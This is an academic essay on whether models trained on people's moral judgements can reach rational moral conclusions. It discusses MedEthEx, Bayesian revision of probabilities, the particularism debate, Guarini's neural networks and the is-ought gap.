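# Rational inference from learned models of moral situations

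## From judged cases to a moral conclusion

A learned moral model is a computer model fitted to cases that people have already judged. Given a description of a new case, it returns a moral answer. Each case is a moral situation, in which someone must act or has acted, and the description gives facts that may bear on what is right. The answer may be a verdict (an all-things-considered answer such as "permissible" or "wrong"), a ranking of the available acts, or a probability, such as a 70 per cent chance that an act is wrong.

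Mathematically, the model is a function, a rule that assigns an output to every input. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, use "policy" to mean the function from situations to verdicts that a system's behaviour expresses. They argue that any system with the power to decide has a policy, because every way of handling a situation, including waiting, leads to some outcome. A language model (a neural network trained to predict text and then, usually, to answer questions) can answer the same question differently on different occasions, so its policy assigns each situation a spread of verdicts.

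According to Zhu and Lazar's *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), most researchers until recently expected machines to get moral understanding from a theory written into a program, from the preferences people reveal in their choices, or from some unknown equivalent of human moral learning. Training language models on internet text, and then on instructions and human feedback, turned out to produce at least a certain kind of moral reasoning. These models now give personal moral advice to millions of users (*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, 2026). Such advice can be a rational conclusion about what is right, or only a prediction of what people would say.

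### A patient refuses treatment

The difference is easier to see in a medical case where a competent adult has refused a beneficial treatment, and the carer who recommended it must decide whether to accept the refusal or try again to persuade the patient. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) describe MedEthEx, a small advisory program they built around this dilemma. They scored each act from −2 (a serious violation) to +2 (the fullest satisfaction) on three duties: preventing harm, improving the patient's quality of life, and respecting the patient's autonomy. A refusal counts as fully autonomous if the patient understands the situation and is free of outside pressure and of inner constraints such as pain or irrational fear. Accepting a fully autonomous refusal scores +2 on autonomy, accepting a doubtful one scores +1, and trying again scores −1.

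The program learned from four cases. Their correct answers came from the intuitions of two published bioethicists and of the project's own ethicist.

| The patient refuses | Accept (harm, benefit, autonomy) | Try again (harm, benefit, autonomy) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| a life-saving antibiotic, because of long-standing religious beliefs | −2, −2, +2 | +2, +2, −1 | accept |
| medicine that would only ease the symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours about its safety | 0, −1, +1 | 0, +1, −1 | accept |
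| chemotherapy that would add a few months of life, believing against the evidence that the cancer is gone | −1, −1, +1 | +1, +1, −1 | try again |
| simple surgery for a large facial growth, apparently out of depression | 0, −2, +1 | 0, +2, −1 | try again |

A carer's third option is to override the refusal and treat the patient by force. Anderson and colleagues excluded this option, so no act in their table scores −2 on autonomy. The exclusion fits guidance for British doctors. *The right to choose*, from the medical defence organisation MDDUS, discusses a competent adult's refusal under the heading "An absolute right to refuse treatment". Israeli law, however, lets an ethics committee override an informed refusal if three conditions hold.

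### Learning from examples

Each row of the table is a training example, which pairs a described instance with a label, the judgement that someone has attached to it. Supervised learning fits a model to such pairs so that it can label new instances. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, trace the underlying idea to Edmund Halley, who in 1693 used records of births and deaths in Breslau to estimate a person's odds of dying within the year. Halley could do this from the pattern in past observations, without a theory of why people die when they do.

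Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron of 1957, an early learning machine, shows how a model can find a rule that sorts examples into two groups. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and gives one answer if the total is positive and the other if it is not. After every mistake, it adjusts the weights. If some set of weights classifies all the examples correctly, the machine will find such a set after a finite number of mistakes.

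No such set of weights exists for the four patients, at least if the model simply weighs what accepting gains on each duty against what it loses. In the antibiotic case, accepting gains three points of autonomy and loses four points on each of the other duties, so the model returns "accept" only if a point of autonomy is worth more than one and a third times the combined value of a point of harm and a point of benefit. In the chemotherapy case, accepting gains two points of autonomy and loses two on each of the others, so the model returns "try again" only if a point of autonomy is worth less than that combined value, which contradicts the first condition. Anderson and colleagues had rejected fixed weights as too crude for the relations between duties, and had their program learn logical rules instead.

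A richer set of candidate rules brings a different danger, that one of them will fit the training examples by luck. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning*, compares learning to picking an archer for a competition after one trial shot each. If enough poor archers take part, one of them will probably hit the bullseye by luck and get the place. Similarly, a rule that answered by coin toss would match four two-way labels one time in sixteen, so among a hundred such rules at least one perfect match is almost certain. A good fit to the training examples therefore proves little. The model needs to generalise, which means succeeding on cases it has not seen, and the usual guarantees assume that the new cases come from the same source as the old ones. The four patients' cases therefore cannot support a conclusion about a parent refusing treatment for a child.

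Machine ethics, the field that tries to build systems that act acceptably, classifies them by the source of their moral content. In top-down systems, people write the principles by hand. The reasoning can be inspected, but the designers must foresee every complication. Bottom-up systems learn from examples, as did Delphi, a neural network trained on people's everyday moral judgements. This spares designers that work, but it is often unclear what the systems have learned. Hybrids combine the two approaches. In *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit (2024) specify by hand which facts count for or against an act, then estimate from decided cases how much each one weighs. MedEthEx is also a hybrid, since people chose the duties and the program learned how they rank. Of the 48 systems that Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) surveyed in *Implementations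 in Machine Ethics*, most were top-down and fewer than a quarter were hybrids. Language models have since shifted the balance towards learning from examples.

### Probabilities and utilities

Models that return probabilities need a way to revise them, and Bayes' rule supplies it. The probability of a hypothesis H after seeing evidence E is

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

Suppose a carer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a patient is refusing a drug because of a misunderstanding, and that 60 per cent of patients who have misunderstood repeat a false rumour about the drug, compared with 5 per cent of other patients. The probability that a patient has misunderstood and repeats a rumour is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, and the probability that a patient has not misunderstood but still repeats one is 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. If this patient repeats a rumour, the carer should raise the chance of a misunderstanding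 to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.04), or 75 per cent.

That figure alone does not settle whether to press the patient, because the carer also needs a view of how good or bad the possible results are. A utility function expresses such a view by giving each outcome a number. The expected utility of an act is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the probability of its outcome. JEREMY, an earlier program by Anderson and colleagues, did this calculation for pleasure alone. It scored each affected person's pleasure from −2 to 2, multiplied the score by 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2 according to how likely the pleasure was, and recommended the act with the highest total. The arithmetic was sound, but Anderson and colleagues moved on to a theory with several duties because the act with the highest total can be killing one person to save five. Better arithmetic cannot correct an error in a utility function, because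 the error is a moral one.

### Three steps that are easily run together

Reaching a moral conclusion about a situation in a hospital ward takes three steps. A person or system must first represent the situation. A model can then predict how people would judge it. Concluding what ought to be done is a further step.

Representing a case already involves moral judgement. The antibiotic patient's refusal scores +2 on autonomy because the ethicists regarded a long-standing religious belief as the patient's own. A carer who saw the belief as an irrational fear would enter +1. Accepting the refusal would then gain no more autonomy than in the chemotherapy case, where the right answer was to try again, and it would score worse on both other duties. Changing that one number reverses the answer before any learned rule is applied. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* uses the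 term "moral sensitivity" for the ability to pick out the morally relevant features of a situation, and it criticises tests built on tidy vignettes for picking out many of those features in advance.

Zhu and Lazar divide moral reasoning into four abilities: finding the morally relevant facts, turning them into considerations, weighing the considerations, and recommending an act that fits the weighing. The first two belong to representation and the last two to the conclusion. Fitting a model to labels rewards predicting what somebody would say, which is not one of the four abilities.

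Language models do separate some of these questions when asked to. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tested six models on 1,296 prompts about a person who witnesses a crime. It varied the seriousness of the crime and the closeness of the witness's relationship with the culprit, and asked whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, and whether the model would. Every model's median rate of "yes" to the first question was above 0.9. The rates at which the models predicted that people would report were much lower and varied widely with the circumstances. When the crime was a burglary by a best friend, OpenAI's o3-mini answered that reporting was right and that people do not do it. The models' own decisions about reporting were closer to their answers about what is right than to their predictions of what people do.

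This is good evidence that a model can distinguish what people do from what is right. It is weaker evidence that the model does more than predict, because the researchers treat the question about rightness as one about socially approved behaviour, which a model could answer by predicting approval. Their check on the models also shows how close prediction is to moral judgement, since they tested the predictions of what people do by having four annotators decide whether each of 80 cases *should* be reported.

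### When an inference is rational

Philosophers distinguish two senses of "rational". Structural rationality is coherence among a person's attitudes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) explains. Substantive rationality is responsiveness to reasons. Three of the standards for a learned moral model come from structural rationality and one comes from substantive rationality.

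Logical validity is the most familiar standard of inference. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. For example, if every competent refusal must be accepted, and this refusal is competent, then the carer must accept it. But a valid argument can still have a wrong conclusion. Someone who finds the conclusion intolerable can restore consistency by giving up a premise, and on one common view of coherence that is just as permissible as accepting the conclusion.

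Probabilities must also be coherent, which means they must obey the rules of probability. A model that gives "override is wrong" a probability of 0.6 and "override is not wrong" 0.41 is incoherent, since the two must sum to 1. Most formal accounts add that new evidence should change probabilities as Bayes' rule describes. This is more disputed, because some philosophers think coherence concerns only what a person believes at a single time.

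Rankings must not be cyclical. If a model ranks accepting above trying again, trying again above overriding, and overriding above accepting, it gives the carer no best act. The traditional argument against such cycles is the money pump, in which a person with cyclical preferences would pay a little for each swap and end up with the original option and less money. Many philosophers reply that the losses are only evidence of the incoherence and do not explain what is wrong with it.

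A model could pass all these tests and still give monstrous answers. For example, a model that answered "override" for every patient would never contradict itself. The remaining standard is therefore that the answer depends on the relevant reasons, such as the patient's understanding and the harm at stake. Libert and colleagues turn part of this standard into a test of behaviour. On their account, a coherent policy gives the same verdicts when a case is reworded without changing its morally relevant features, and responds when those features change. The test requires a view about which features are relevant, but not an agreed right answer.

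Some philosophers use "rational" to mean only coherent, and would call the always-override model rational but badly wrong. That dispute is partly about words, but whichever meaning is used, a moral conclusion that ignores the reasons in the case gives a carer no good ground to act on. A conclusion can also meet every standard, and so be rational on the evidence, but still be mistaken. For example, a carer may make every sensible check and accept a patient's refusal, then learn that the patient was hiding a confusion nobody could have detected.

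### An accurate prediction and a wrong conclusion

Suppose that a survey puts the antibiotic case to the public and 80 per cent say that the doctors should treat the patient by force. A model trained on similar surveys correctly predicts this result. Yet the ethicists behind MedEthEx held that the carer must accept the refusal, because a fully autonomous decision about a patient's own body is the patient's to make. If they are right, "override" is the wrong conclusion, and a more accurate model of public opinion would give the same wrong answer with more confidence.

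The inference from "most people judge that the carer should override" to "the carer should override" is invalid without the further premise that what most people judge right is right. No survey can establish that premise. Tolmeijer and colleagues give a counterexample: until about a century and a half ago, people in large parts of the world broadly agreed that slavery was acceptable. They add that consulting experts instead of the public does not solve the problem, since ethicists disagree deeply and the law does not cover most everyday moral questions.

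A more modest premise is that people's judgements are evidence of what is right. By Bayes' rule, the strength of this evidence depends on how much more likely people would be to favour overriding if it were right than if it were wrong. If they answer from a careful view of what patients are owed, the survey may be strong evidence. If most of them are simply expressing dislike of the patient's religion, they would favour overriding whether or not it was right, so the 80 per cent figure should not change the carer's view.

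## Do moral verdicts form a pattern that can be learned?

Examples can teach a model something about a new moral situation only if verdicts follow some pattern. Whether they do is at issue in a philosophical dispute about moral principles. Generalists think that principles such as "keep your promises" are the best way to understand morality. Particularists think that an act is right or wrong because of the features of the particular case, and that moral thought does not depend on principles. On the most radical versions of particularism, nothing about one case carries over to the next, so a model fitted to examples could only memorize them.

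### Why a function is not enough

Nearly everyone in the dispute accepts supervenience, the thesis that two cases cannot differ morally without differing in some non-moral respect. If overriding one patient's refusal was wrong and overriding another's was not, the two cases must differ in some other way, such as how well each patient understood the treatment.

Supervenience guarantees that there is a function from non-moral facts to verdicts. Imagine a list that describes every possible case completely in non-moral terms, with the correct verdict beside each description. If the same description appeared twice with different verdicts, two cases would differ only morally, which supervenience rules out. Each description therefore has exactly one verdict, which is all a function requires. But the descriptions must be complete. Two patients with identical scores in the MedEthEx table could require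 different verdicts because of a fact the table omits, and then no rule that used only the scores could be right about both.

A function can exist without being learnable. A telephone directory assigns a number to every subscriber, but someone who memorises the first thousand entries cannot work out the next one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), particularists and generalists agree that the function guaranteed by supervenience is not a moral principle. It may be a huge list of alternatives, full of irrelevant detail, that explains nothing.

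Suppose a description has 20 yes/no features, such as whether the act breaks a promise and whether anyone dies. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible combinations. An additive rule, like the Perceptron's, gives each feature a weight, and the verdict is "permissible" if the total passes a threshold. A learner therefore has to find only 21 numbers, the 20 weights and the threshold. For rules of this kind, the number of examples needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to how many numbers must be found, so a few hundred cases can be enough to predict most verdicts.

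If the verdicts have no pattern, the learner must see every combination. A thousand examples would cover less than 0.1 per cent of them, and the learner would have to guess the rest. Even after 1,048,575 cases, the learner could not infer the last verdict, because the verdicts already seen would fit "permissible" and "wrong" equally well.

Many patterns are possible between these extremes. For example, breaking a promise may matter less if the promise was made under threat, so a rule might need an adjustment for each pair of features as well as a weight for each feature.

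| What the verdict depends on | Quantities to learn |
|---|---|
| each feature separately | 21 |
| each feature and each pair | 211 |
| each feature, pair and group of three | 1,351 |
| the whole combination, with no pattern | 1,048,576 |

Context can therefore matter a great deal without putting the verdicts out of a learner's reach.

### The argument from finite learners

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) that moral verdicts must have a pattern, because people learn moral words. They start from a judgement that changes as facts come in. An act seems wrong because it breaks a promise, then right when we learn that breaking the promise saved a life, then wrong again when we learn that many more people died as a result. These reversals can still fit a pattern. An additive rule that gives −1 to the broken promise, +3 to the life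 saved and −10 to the further deaths produces totals of −1, +2 and −8, which match the three judgements.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* sets out the main argument in four steps:

1. Worlds that are identical in every natural respect are morally identical.
2. There is therefore a true statement of the form "whatever has N is right", where N is a list of alternatives that covers every natural way of being right.
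3. The alternatives on the list must have something in common.
4. A true statement that links such a common feature to rightness is a moral principle, so there are moral principles.

Most of the controversy is about the third step. There may be infinitely many right acts, and each person encounters only finitely many, yet people who have learned the word "right" can apply it to acts they have never come across. Jackson, Pettit and Smith think this would be impossible if right acts had nothing in common for a learner to pick up.

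Jackson, Pettit and Smith allow the common element to be complicated. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, explains this with Wittgenstein's example of games. One game may share a feature F1 with a second, the second F2 with a third, and the third F3 with a fourth, while no feature is common to all four. Every one of them still has F1 or F2 or F3. Jackson, Pettit and Smith count this "disjunctive" property as a commonality, and think that a learner could grasp it without being able to state it.

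### Reasons that change with their context

Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, defends holism of reasons. On this view, a feature that counts for an act in one case may count against it, or not at all, in another. A remark's humour is often a reason to make it, but may be no reason at all if the remark is also offensive. The humour may count only if the audience is receptive, and it may count for more if the mood is needlessly gloomy. The opposing view, atomism, holds that a reason always counts in the same direction.

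Even if holism is true, the effects of context may follow rules that a model could learn. "Humour counts in favour of a remark if the audience is receptive and the remark is not offensive" is a rule about three features, and a model with terms for combinations of three features could learn it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar reading of Kant, on which a person's happiness counts in favour of an act only when it is consistent with the moral law. Dancy responds that if holism is true, any principles that happened to hold would be "cosmic accidents". Generalists answer that this depends on what moral properties are. If goodness is pleasure without malice, a principle about such pleasure is not an accident, even though the value of pleasure varies with context.

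A particularist could go further and deny that any finite rule maps the reasons in a case to a verdict. Selim Berker objects that this leaves the idea of a reason empty. A reason is something that counts in favour of an act, and it is hard to see what "counting in favour" means if no finite rule describes how reasons combine.

The shapelessness thesis, usually credited to John McDowell, poses a different challenge. It holds that the acts a moral term applies to share no pattern that can be stated in non-moral terms. Tsu gives the example of a grown man who dresses in colourful clothes and dances for his aged parents. Someone brought up in Chinese culture may recognise this as an act of filial piety. An outsider could watch several such dances and notice everything they have in common without understanding why they are pious. On McDowell's view, competence with a moral word comes from sharing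 the interests and feelings of the people who use it. The movements alone need not contain a pattern that an outsider could use to identify new cases.

McDowell argues only that supervenience leaves room for shapelessness, not that moral terms are shapeless. Väyrynen writes in *Shapelessness in Context* that nobody has argued directly for the thesis, and that the strongest conclusion its defenders explicitly advocate is that it may be true for all anyone knows. Väyrynen also points out that a pattern too complex for human language or thought would still be a pattern, so people's failure to state one does not show that moral terms are shapeless.

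Väyrynen mainly objects that shapelessness, if it exists, is probably not special to morality. The things that count as pain or belief may also have nothing in common that can be stated without psychological words. People still learn to apply "pain" and "belief" to new cases, so if these terms are shapeless too, shapelessness alone cannot make a term unlearnable.

### Learning without a common feature

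Dancy's reply to the argument from finite learners draws on the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, who found that people identify typical members of a category faster than untypical ones, so they are quicker to recognise that a robin is a bird than that a penguin is. On Rosch's theory, people learn the properties of typical birds, such as flying and having feathers, and count something as a bird if it has enough of them. Dancy suggests that people learn "right" in the same way.

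Suppose an act counts as cruel if it has at least three of six typical features. An act with the first three features and an act with the last three are both cruel but share none of the six. Yet a rule that gives each feature a weight of 1 and sets the threshold at three classifies all 64 combinations correctly. Whether "at least three of the six" is something cruel acts have in common depends on what "common" means, but a machine can learn the rule from examples either way.

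Tsu adds other ways people could learn a word without finding a common property. They may learn defaults, which are generalisations with exceptions. Someone told that Tweety is a bird infers that Tweety flies, but withdraws the inference on hearing that Tweety is a penguin. People also apply the word "jade" consistently to jadeite and nephrite, two minerals with different structures and chemistry. "Being jadeite or nephrite" is a common property only in a trivial sense, and Tsu fairly says that such a property would not give moral theorists the principles they want.

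These examples weaken the claim that right acts must share a single natural property. But they do not show that someone could learn a word whose uses had no regularity, since prototypes, defaults and a short list of kinds are all regularities. Tsu's remaining objection is that whether two things are alike depends on a measure of similarity, which Jackson, Pettit and Smith do not supply. This is a problem for their argument. It also matters for machines, because a model's features and design determine which cases it treats as alike, and a poor choice can hide a real pattern.

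### Moral knowledge as a skill

Dancy also suggested that artificial neural networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without principles. A network joins many simple units that each work much like the Perceptron, and it too learns by adjusting its weights. No one ever enters a sentence such as "killing is wrong". Howard and Muntean take up the idea in *Artificial Moral Cognition* (2017). They propose an artificial moral agent that learns patterns from data on human behaviour instead of following rules, and present it as an illustration of particularism.

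The philosopher Paul Churchland reached a similar view from neuroscience. In *Rules*, he points out that chimpanzees and wolves maintain a social order without language to state its rules. He also describes an aunt who lost all use of language after a stroke. She could no longer understand a rule, but she still comforted crying children and divided pastries fairly among them. Expert basketball players have a similar kind of knowledge, since they could not recall and apply thousands of written rules in the time it takes to pass a ball.

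Churchland proposes instead that a brain represents a situation as a pattern of activity across a large population of neurons. Each possible pattern is a point in a space with one dimension for every neuron. Experience divides the space into regions, and typical examples of a category, its prototypes, lie near the middle of its region. On his account, a person recognises an act as cruel or fair by responding to it with a pattern in the right region. People learn morality as examples slowly shape these regions, much as a child learns to recognise faces.

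This is a plausible account of how people can judge without consulting rules, but their judgements may still fit rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares moral judgement to grammar, where a fluent speaker can simply "see" that a sentence is ungrammatical even if grammar has rules that the speaker could not state.

### Guarini's networks

Marcello Guarini, a philosopher at the University of Windsor, put Dancy's suggestion into practice. *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)* (Wallach, 2007) describes his first experiment, in which he trained a network on 22 short cases labelled "permissible" or "impermissible". For example, Jack killing Jill was labelled permissible when innocent lives were saved and impermissible when Jack made a lot of money. The network then classified 38 further cases fairly well. However, unless Jack and Jill did exactly the same things in the training cases,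 the network could learn a morally irrelevant regularity and become biased against one sex.

Guarini reported a larger experiment in *Moral Case Classification and the Nonlocality of Reasons* (2013), with 59 training cases and 267 test cases. In each, Jack or Jill kills the other or allows the other to die, with motives and consequences drawn from lists of six and eight. The network was recurrent, so it read a case one phrase at a time and stored information about the earlier phrases. Eight input units received a code for the current phrase, and 24 hidden units combined it with copies of their own earlier values, held in 24 context units. A single output unit was trained to output 1 for permissible and −1 for impermissible. Training went much better when Guarini set targets at stages during a case instead of only at the end, and some networks could not learn at all without these intermediate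 targets.

One group of cases follows a thought experiment by Judith Jarvis Thomson, in which kidnappers connect a person to a violinist who will die without the use of that person's kidneys. Guarini labelled it permissible to let someone die to free oneself from an imposed burden, but impermissible to kill for the same purpose. The training set had four cases of each type, and the network classified all 33 unseen cases of each type the same way as the examples. It had 192 weights between its input and hidden units alone, more than three for every training case, which gave it ample capacity to memorise them, but its answers on the unseen cases show that it did more than memorise.

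Guarini then tested how single features contributed to the network's verdicts. The network classified "Jack kills Jill" as impermissible, although it had never trained on that case by itself. When Guarini replaced the act with a meaningless code and kept only the freedom from a burden, the network classified the case as permissible. Apparently, killing counted against an act and freedom from a burden counted for it. A holist could still object that the two features form an indivisible reason when they occur together.

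Guarini examined the network's hidden units, whose 24 values place each case at a point in a 24-dimensional space. He measured how close a case lay to the permissible and to the impermissible cases with the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how spread out each group is. In one dimension, a point 3 units from the centre of a group with a standard deviation of 3 is at a distance of 1, while a point 2 units from the centre of a group with a standard deviation of 0.5 is at a distance of 4. By this measure, a case of killing to escape a burden lay closer to the permissible cases, even though the network classified it as impermissible.

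Guarini's explanation is that killing counts against the act and freedom counts for it at both stages, but freedom weighs more among the hidden units and killing weighs more at the output. If killing for freedom were one indivisible reason against the act, it would be hard to explain why the case lay near the permissible ones. Guarini therefore describes the network in terms of contributory standards, which specify whether a feature counts for or against an act but not how much. They are principles about pro tanto reasons, which are reasons that can be outweighed.

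The experiment is weaker evidence about morality than about the network. Guarini chose the labels, and a simple additive rule that gives −3 to killing, −1 to allowing to die and +2 to freedom from a burden would produce the same verdicts on all the combinations just described. The experiment therefore cannot show what a network would do if moral reasons interacted in more complex ways.

### Why contributory standards stay

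Guarini's more general argument does not depend on these labels. Suppose that killing and saving lives have no moral tendency of their own, and count for or against an act only within a complete case. Learning how killing counts in one case would then give no guidance about the next, and people would be what Guarini calls "massive lookup tables". To apply what they learn to new cases, learners must treat features as counting for or against an act at least by default. Dancy's more moderate holism accepts such defaults, so the argument defeats only the extreme view that there are none.

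Guarini argues against the moderate view with three cases in which a large person is stuck in the only exit from a cave full of people. The people inside can escape by killing the person in the first case, by gravely wounding them in the second, and by asking them to make a little effort in the third. Even if saving everyone is enough to make all three acts permissible, the killing is morally much more like the wounding than like the request. A natural explanation is that the objection to killing still counts when saving lives outweighs it. The resemblance would be puzzling if saving lives cancelled that objection altogether.

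Revising a verdict raises further difficulties. Someone who thinks it is permissible to disconnect the violinist, but not to end a pregnancy caused by rape, may come to see the cases as alike and change one of the verdicts. To do this, they must compare the cases and judge whether any difference between them, such as that between killing and letting die, justifies different verdicts. The first network could not do this, derive a principle or give a rationale for its classifications. In *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* (2013), Guarini argues that such a network cannot represent reasons to itself or offer them to others, although a higher-level process could use the similarities it has learned.

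New concepts can also change a verdict. Descriptions of a rape and an enslavement may have no features in common, yet a person who learns the concept of autonomy can suddenly see that both acts violate autonomy. Guarini's network could not use that concept without further training on cases that mentioned it.

People can take part in this kind of revision only if they can state the relevant standards. Guarini's *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (2010) calls a standard "surveyable" if it is short and simple enough for conscious reasoning, and suggests that a standard as long as an encyclopaedia volume is probably not. A computer could apply a much longer one. Guarini therefore takes seriously a position between the two camps, on which features tend strongly to count one way but have too many exceptions to list. Moral verdicts could then be learned even though nobody could write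 down the whole pattern.

### What networks trained on text can show

Networks that learn from moral text use far more varied cases than Guarini's. When such a network predicts the labels of unseen cases much better than chance, the labels must have some pattern that is detectable from its input. This refutes the idea that moral judgements are as patternless as the entries in a telephone directory. It is less clear how much the network has learned, because *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling* (Fitzgerald, 2024) found that classifiers of moral text were substantially less accurate on contrast sets, which are made of slightly altered test cases.

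Good predictions do not refute shapelessness, because ordinary text is full of moral vocabulary. Saying in a story that someone "betrays" a friend or "bullies" a colleague already groups the act with others in moral terms. McDowell never denied that someone who shares a moral outlook can learn to apply its words, and text written by people records such outlooks. MedEthEx does not test shapelessness either, for a similar reason, since its inputs were scores on moral duties.

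One result is consistent with shapelessness but doesn't establish it. *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* (2025) trained models to sort everyday situations by moral foundation, a broad type of moral concern such as care or fairness. The models did markedly better on the training cases than on unseen ones. More training data brought no improvement on unseen cases in one dataset and only a marginal gain in another. The researchers attribute this to situations with very different meanings sharing a label. Models were better at classifying short statements of moral rules, which already convey the relevant foundation, than descriptions of situations. We would expect these results if the categories were shapeless, but also if they had a complicated pattern that these models failed to find. The labels were also types of moral concern rather than verdicts.

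A network's success also doesn't settle the dispute about holism. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019) compared networks with simpler models in predicting people's choices in the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare. The last layer of each network weighed features to give each side a value, much as the simpler models did, but three hidden layers first built those features from the original description. Such a network can be additive in the features it constructed while still being holistic in the features people gave it.

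A fairer test of shapelessness would describe cases without any moral vocabulary, train a model on some kinds of wrong, and test it on kinds that look quite different. The labels would also have to be correct, because the thesis is about which acts are wrong, not which acts people call wrong. If a model succeeded, that would be strong evidence of a pattern in non-moral terms, since its weights are a finite set of numbers that fix an answer for every description. The pattern would be enough for a learned moral model if it kept giving correct answers about new kinds of case. This would hold even if it were only a long list of alternatives with no real similarity, as a defender of shapelessness could reply.

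## What the training judgements are evidence of

A fair test of whether moral verdicts follow a pattern needs correct labels, but a label only records what someone judged. *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion* (Awad, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) defines a training case as two acts, each scored on a set of duties as in MedEthEx, and a record of which act an expert or a member of the public considers preferable. The learned rule summarises these opinions. Whether a machine ought to follow the rule depends on whether the opinions were good, and Awad and colleagues warn that the public can be biased, badly informed or willing to sacrifice a minority's interests.

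### The is–ought gap

David Hume complained in the eighteenth century that writers on morality move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining the step. In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) apply this complaint to machines that learn values from behaviour. They adopt the philosopher Daniel Singer's version of the gap between "is" and "ought", on which no valid argument leads from non-normative premises to "a relevantly normative conclusion". "Many people find deception unethical" is non-normative because it reports what people think, whereas "Lying is unethical" is normative. The word "relevantly" excludes tricks such as inferring "grass is green or lying is wrong" from "grass is green".

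Adding the premise that machines ought to have our values would make the argument valid, but Kim and colleagues ask what facts could justify that premise. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from Twitter users, and withdrew it within a day because it was repeating their racist and misogynistic remarks. Kim and colleagues argue that filtering out the worst users would not solve the problem, because ordinary people often act against their own moral beliefs without noticing. For example, they may favour their own group or overlook misconduct that profits them. Research has also found that professional ethicists' intuitions are about as vulnerable to irrelevant influences as anyone else's.

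Labels could still be evidence of what is right, as a thermometer reading is evidence of a fever. But manufacturers can check thermometers against known temperatures. A researcher who wants to check how often a group of judges is right must already know the right answers to some of the questions, and taking those answers from the same judges would be circular.

### Principles plus observation

Kim and colleagues propose taking moral content from principles that ethical theory can defend, and using observation only for facts. Their system consists of action plans of the form "if these reasons apply, do this". Each principle turns a plan into a "test proposition", which must be true for the plan to be ethical.

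One principle, generalisation, requires that people could still act on their reasons if everyone with the same reasons did the same. Suppose someone steals a watch from an open display because they want one and can get away with it. The test proposition is that the thief could rationally expect to get away with it even if everyone in that position stole. A survey of shop owners might show that this is false because they would improve security if theft became widespread. Similarly, a plan to use an ambulance's siren on every trip fails if drivers would learn to ignore sirens.

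Another principle requires the act that can be expected to do the most good overall, among those the other principles allow. Public opinion matters here because it can affect an act's consequences. Pushing into traffic without waiting for a gap may be safe where drivers expect it, but may cause a crash where they think it unacceptable and so make no allowance for it. A model of local opinion would therefore help to identify the right act, although that opinion does not make the act right.

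The last principle, respect for autonomy, forbids plans that conflict with other people's ethical plans unless they have given informed consent.

This division of labour respects the is–ought gap, but someone still has to defend the principles, which Kim and colleagues expressly do not try to do. The results also depend on how the system describes a person's reasons. A thief who would steal only from one shop on one afternoon could expect to succeed even if everyone with exactly those reasons did the same. Kim and colleagues exclude such plans by requiring the description to use the most general reasons that the person takes to justify the act. Someone must then identify those reasons, which behaviour may not reveal.

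### Right answers by luck

Olson (2022), in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, argues that even with correct labels, a purely empirical system is right only by luck, because it would have learned the opposite from the opposite labels. Olson calls a view that rests only on empirical evidence "normative belief", and reserves "normative knowledge" for views correctly grounded in first principles, such as the worth of a human being. Conventions differ because people can learn them only from one another, and no first principle could show that a custom such as wearing a suit to a meeting is mistaken.

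To measure a system's reliance on luck, Olson adapts a task that psychologists have used to study how children distinguish morality from convention. The tester trains the system on ordinary labels, then on a second set with reversed labels and spurious exceptions, such as "you can harm others in a coffeeshop". The system should change its verdicts about conventions but not about harming people.

Passing this test would show that a system is hard to corrupt, which is useful, but not that its principles are correct. A system with a false built-in principle would resist correction just as strongly. Olson raises the related objection that built-in principles are also testimony, so the designers have merely ranked their own above everyone else's. Olson replies that the principles should be very abstract, and so less dependent on the outlook of one society, but concedes that the objection is serious.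 Even with abstract principles, someone must decide what counts as harm.

The argument from luck is also weaker than it seems. A weather model trained on falsified records would give bad forecasts, but that does not make a model trained on accurate records merely lucky. Its forecasts are trustworthy if a reliable process produced the records. The same could be true of a model trained on moral labels, if people's judgements reliably track whatever makes an act right or wrong.

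### What the label "wrong" could be evidence of

If an annotator labels it "wrong" to treat the antibiotic patient by force, the label is, on any view, evidence of what the annotator thinks, and perhaps of how the researchers framed the question. Delphi's developers present its answers only as descriptions of people's judgements. *Meta-ethics and AI* (Lu 2026) likewise describes the ethics of current AI systems as an extension of their designers' ethics, shaped partly by the raters whose preferences guide training. Whether the label is evidence of anything more depends on what moral judgements are about.

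A moral realist thinks that some acts are wrong whatever anyone believes. Olson (2025), in *A Formal Theory of Norms*, similarly defines morality as objective norms that may be absent from the minds and behaviour of every population. For a realist, the label is evidence that forced treatment is wrong if the annotator is sensitive to the facts that make it wrong. A whole society of annotators could be mistaken.

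For a relativist, acts are right or wrong only relative to a standard, such as that of a society. A representative survey of that society is then much stronger evidence, although individuals can still misapply their own society's standard. The main danger becomes pooling judgements from different societies. If 60 annotators from one society say "wrong" and 40 from another say "permissible", a realist may suspect that one group is mistaken. A relativist may conclude that both are right, in which case a model trained on the majority label gives the second society the wrong answer.

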